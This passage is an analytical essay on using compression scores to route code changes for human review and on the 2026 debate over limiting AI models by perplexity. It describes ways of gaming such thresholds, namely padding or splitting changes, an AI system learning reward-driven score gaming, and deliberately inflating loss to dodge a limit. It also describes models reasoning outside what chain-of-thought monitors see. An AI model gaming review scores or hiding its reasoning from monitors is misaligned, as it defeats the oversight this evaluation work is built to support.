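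The company can also check whether the complexity score helps predict which errors are missed among changes of similar length. It sorts the changes into four equal bands by number of lines and pairs each missed error with every caught error in the same band, which gives 180 pairs. Suppose the missed error has the higher complexity score in 95 of them, or 53%. That is barely better than chance, so the company drops the score and uses the length bands instead. From the shortest band to the longest, the engineers caught 19, 19, 17 and 13 errors, so the two bands of shorter changes pass and the two of longer ones don't. The company should confirm this with new changes, because it chose length after looking at these results.

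The engineers' confidence performed worst here. It also can't be used to choose who reviews a change, because an engineer can report it only after the 45 minutes. Low confidence can still trigger a second review, but the mistaken claims of understanding in Scalabrino's study suggest that confidence alone is a weak safeguard.

### Gaming, drift and tired reviewers

When a threshold determines which changes get extra review, developers who want quick approval have a reason to stay under it. They can lower an average score per token by padding the change. Suppose a change of 400 tokens averages 3 bits per token. Adding 800 tokens of routine comments at half a bit each lowers the average to 1.33 bits, although the engineer has three times as much to read. A total score would instead rise from 1,200 bits to 1,600. But a developer can get lower totals by splitting the change into four smaller ones,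 each scored separately, and a fault in how the pieces interact may then not be visible in any of them.

Simplifying the code also lowers the score, and it may help the reviewer. To test whether it does, the company can plant the same errors in the original and simplified versions and give them to different engineers. Simplifying helped if the engineers catch more errors in the simplified versions; otherwise it only lowered the score.

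An AI system can learn to game the score without anyone intending it. If a company trains its system using a reward for changes that pass review quickly, it also rewards low scores, much as Wen and colleagues' training rewarded programs that passed simple tests. Keeping the score out of training, removing comments before scoring, and scoring related changes together all make the score harder to game.

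A new version of the AI system can change how often engineers miss errors at a given score, and an update to the language model that computes the scores can shift every score. The company should therefore freeze the scoring model and repeat the full test whenever the AI system changes. Between full tests, it can plant ten errors a month in each passing band and flag the band if engineers miss three or more. If engineers still catch 95% of errors, a band will be flagged by mistake in about 1% of months. If their detection rate has dropped to 70%, the band has a 62% chance of being flagged in the first month and an 85% chance within two months.

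As the engineers learn the codebase, they may get better at finding bugs, but they may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if one person writes them all. If they catch more planted errors while just as many natural bugs reach users, they have probably learned the style of the planted ones.

The effect of tiredness is hard to measure from a small sample. Suppose the engineers catch 18 of 20 errors in the morning and 13 of 20 late in the afternoon. A gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time even if the hour made no difference, so the company needs more data before it changes anyone's schedule. Random order matters here too, because if the engineers always left the longest changes until last, a threshold based on length would partly reflect how tired they were.

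### Pachocki's proposal to limit models by perplexity

AI companies are discussing a threshold for whole models that also uses a compression score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict unseen text, as measured by perplexity or, equivalently, its logarithm, the loss.

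Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is an average per token in natural-logarithm units. It is therefore the code length used to score outputs, converted from bits and divided by the number of tokens. A company scores outputs by having one model encode many of them, whereas OpenAI scores models by having many of them encode the same text from its own private code.

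The loss figures below come from Pachocki's essay, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct next token.

| | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
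| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what models can do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the decline in loss sped up in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

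Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Stanciuc notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

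### Kaplan's reply

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through training design or test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

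The loss in question belongs to the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding successful outputs. Kaplan compares it with a capability index that Anthropic calculates for each finished model:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
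| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's own chart includes a similar pair. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

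These pairs show that a limit on loss alone would have allowed large gains in capability. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which would combine perplexity with "other measurements". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of such a limit. One concerns advances outside pretraining, a point Pachocki had conceded. The others are that companies' scores are hard to compare, that the score has little connection to evaluations anyone could act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Still, big drops in loss tend to come with more capable models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

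Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress by less if companies moved their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

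Companies could also miscount unintentionally. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.76 per token. Another model compresses the text equally well but splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its average loss is 0.61 and it looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, found that such differences shifted perplexity by up to 21.6% across 19 models. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens mostly solves this, but Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models on different private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Outsiders cannot check either curve without access to that code.

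A limit on perplexity would also be easy to game deliberately, and it gives developers a reason to make a strong model look worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 of the test text contains a Z, and a developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of about one in 500 million. That adds about 20 to the loss on each such token and about 0.1 to the average loss, which would cancel more than seven months of progress at the 2026 rate. This would be obvious to an auditor who could see the loss on each token, but not to one who saw only the average. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

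### Perplexity describes a model, not an output or an evaluator

A limit on a model's loss cannot determine which outputs to flag, because that depends on the output, the evaluator and the time available, and the loss does not change with any of them. A model with a loss of 0.76 has the same loss whether it is writing a short log that is easy to check or a 40,000-line program that nobody can check. The loss also stays the same if a specialist replaces a novice as the evaluator, or if the evaluator gets three hours instead of fifteen minutes.

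The published figures also lack a human baseline. OpenAI's chart shows only models, and oaoage's account of Kaplan's figures gives no score for people. Even measuring how well programmers predict the next token of OpenAI's code would not show which code they can check.

Some evidence suggests that models with lower loss are harder to oversee. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower perplexity in the base model makes a model better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for this link. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would then see less of how the model reached its answer. But the OpenAI researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, and a person can often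 check a proof or a patch without knowing how its author thought of it.

Loss can also stay the same while outputs become harder to check. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, people had more trouble judging a model's solutions after reinforcement learning had rewarded it only for correct answers. The base model's loss doesn't change during such training, so a limit on that loss would not have detected the effect.

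To find out whether loss predicts human failures, researchers would have to run the same planted-error test on the outputs of several models, with the same kind of evaluator and the same budget. OpenAI has published losses for 13 models, so the sample would be small, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people and monitors oversee the actions of AI agents, which is closer to a test of evaluators.

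Pachocki's milestone could include such a test. Before crossing a limit, a developer might have to show that named evaluators with a stated budget catch more than 75% of the errors or acts of sabotage planted in the new model's work, even at the lower end of the interval estimate. The developer would have to repeat the test after reinforcement learning, which changes the outputs people have to check but not the base model's loss.
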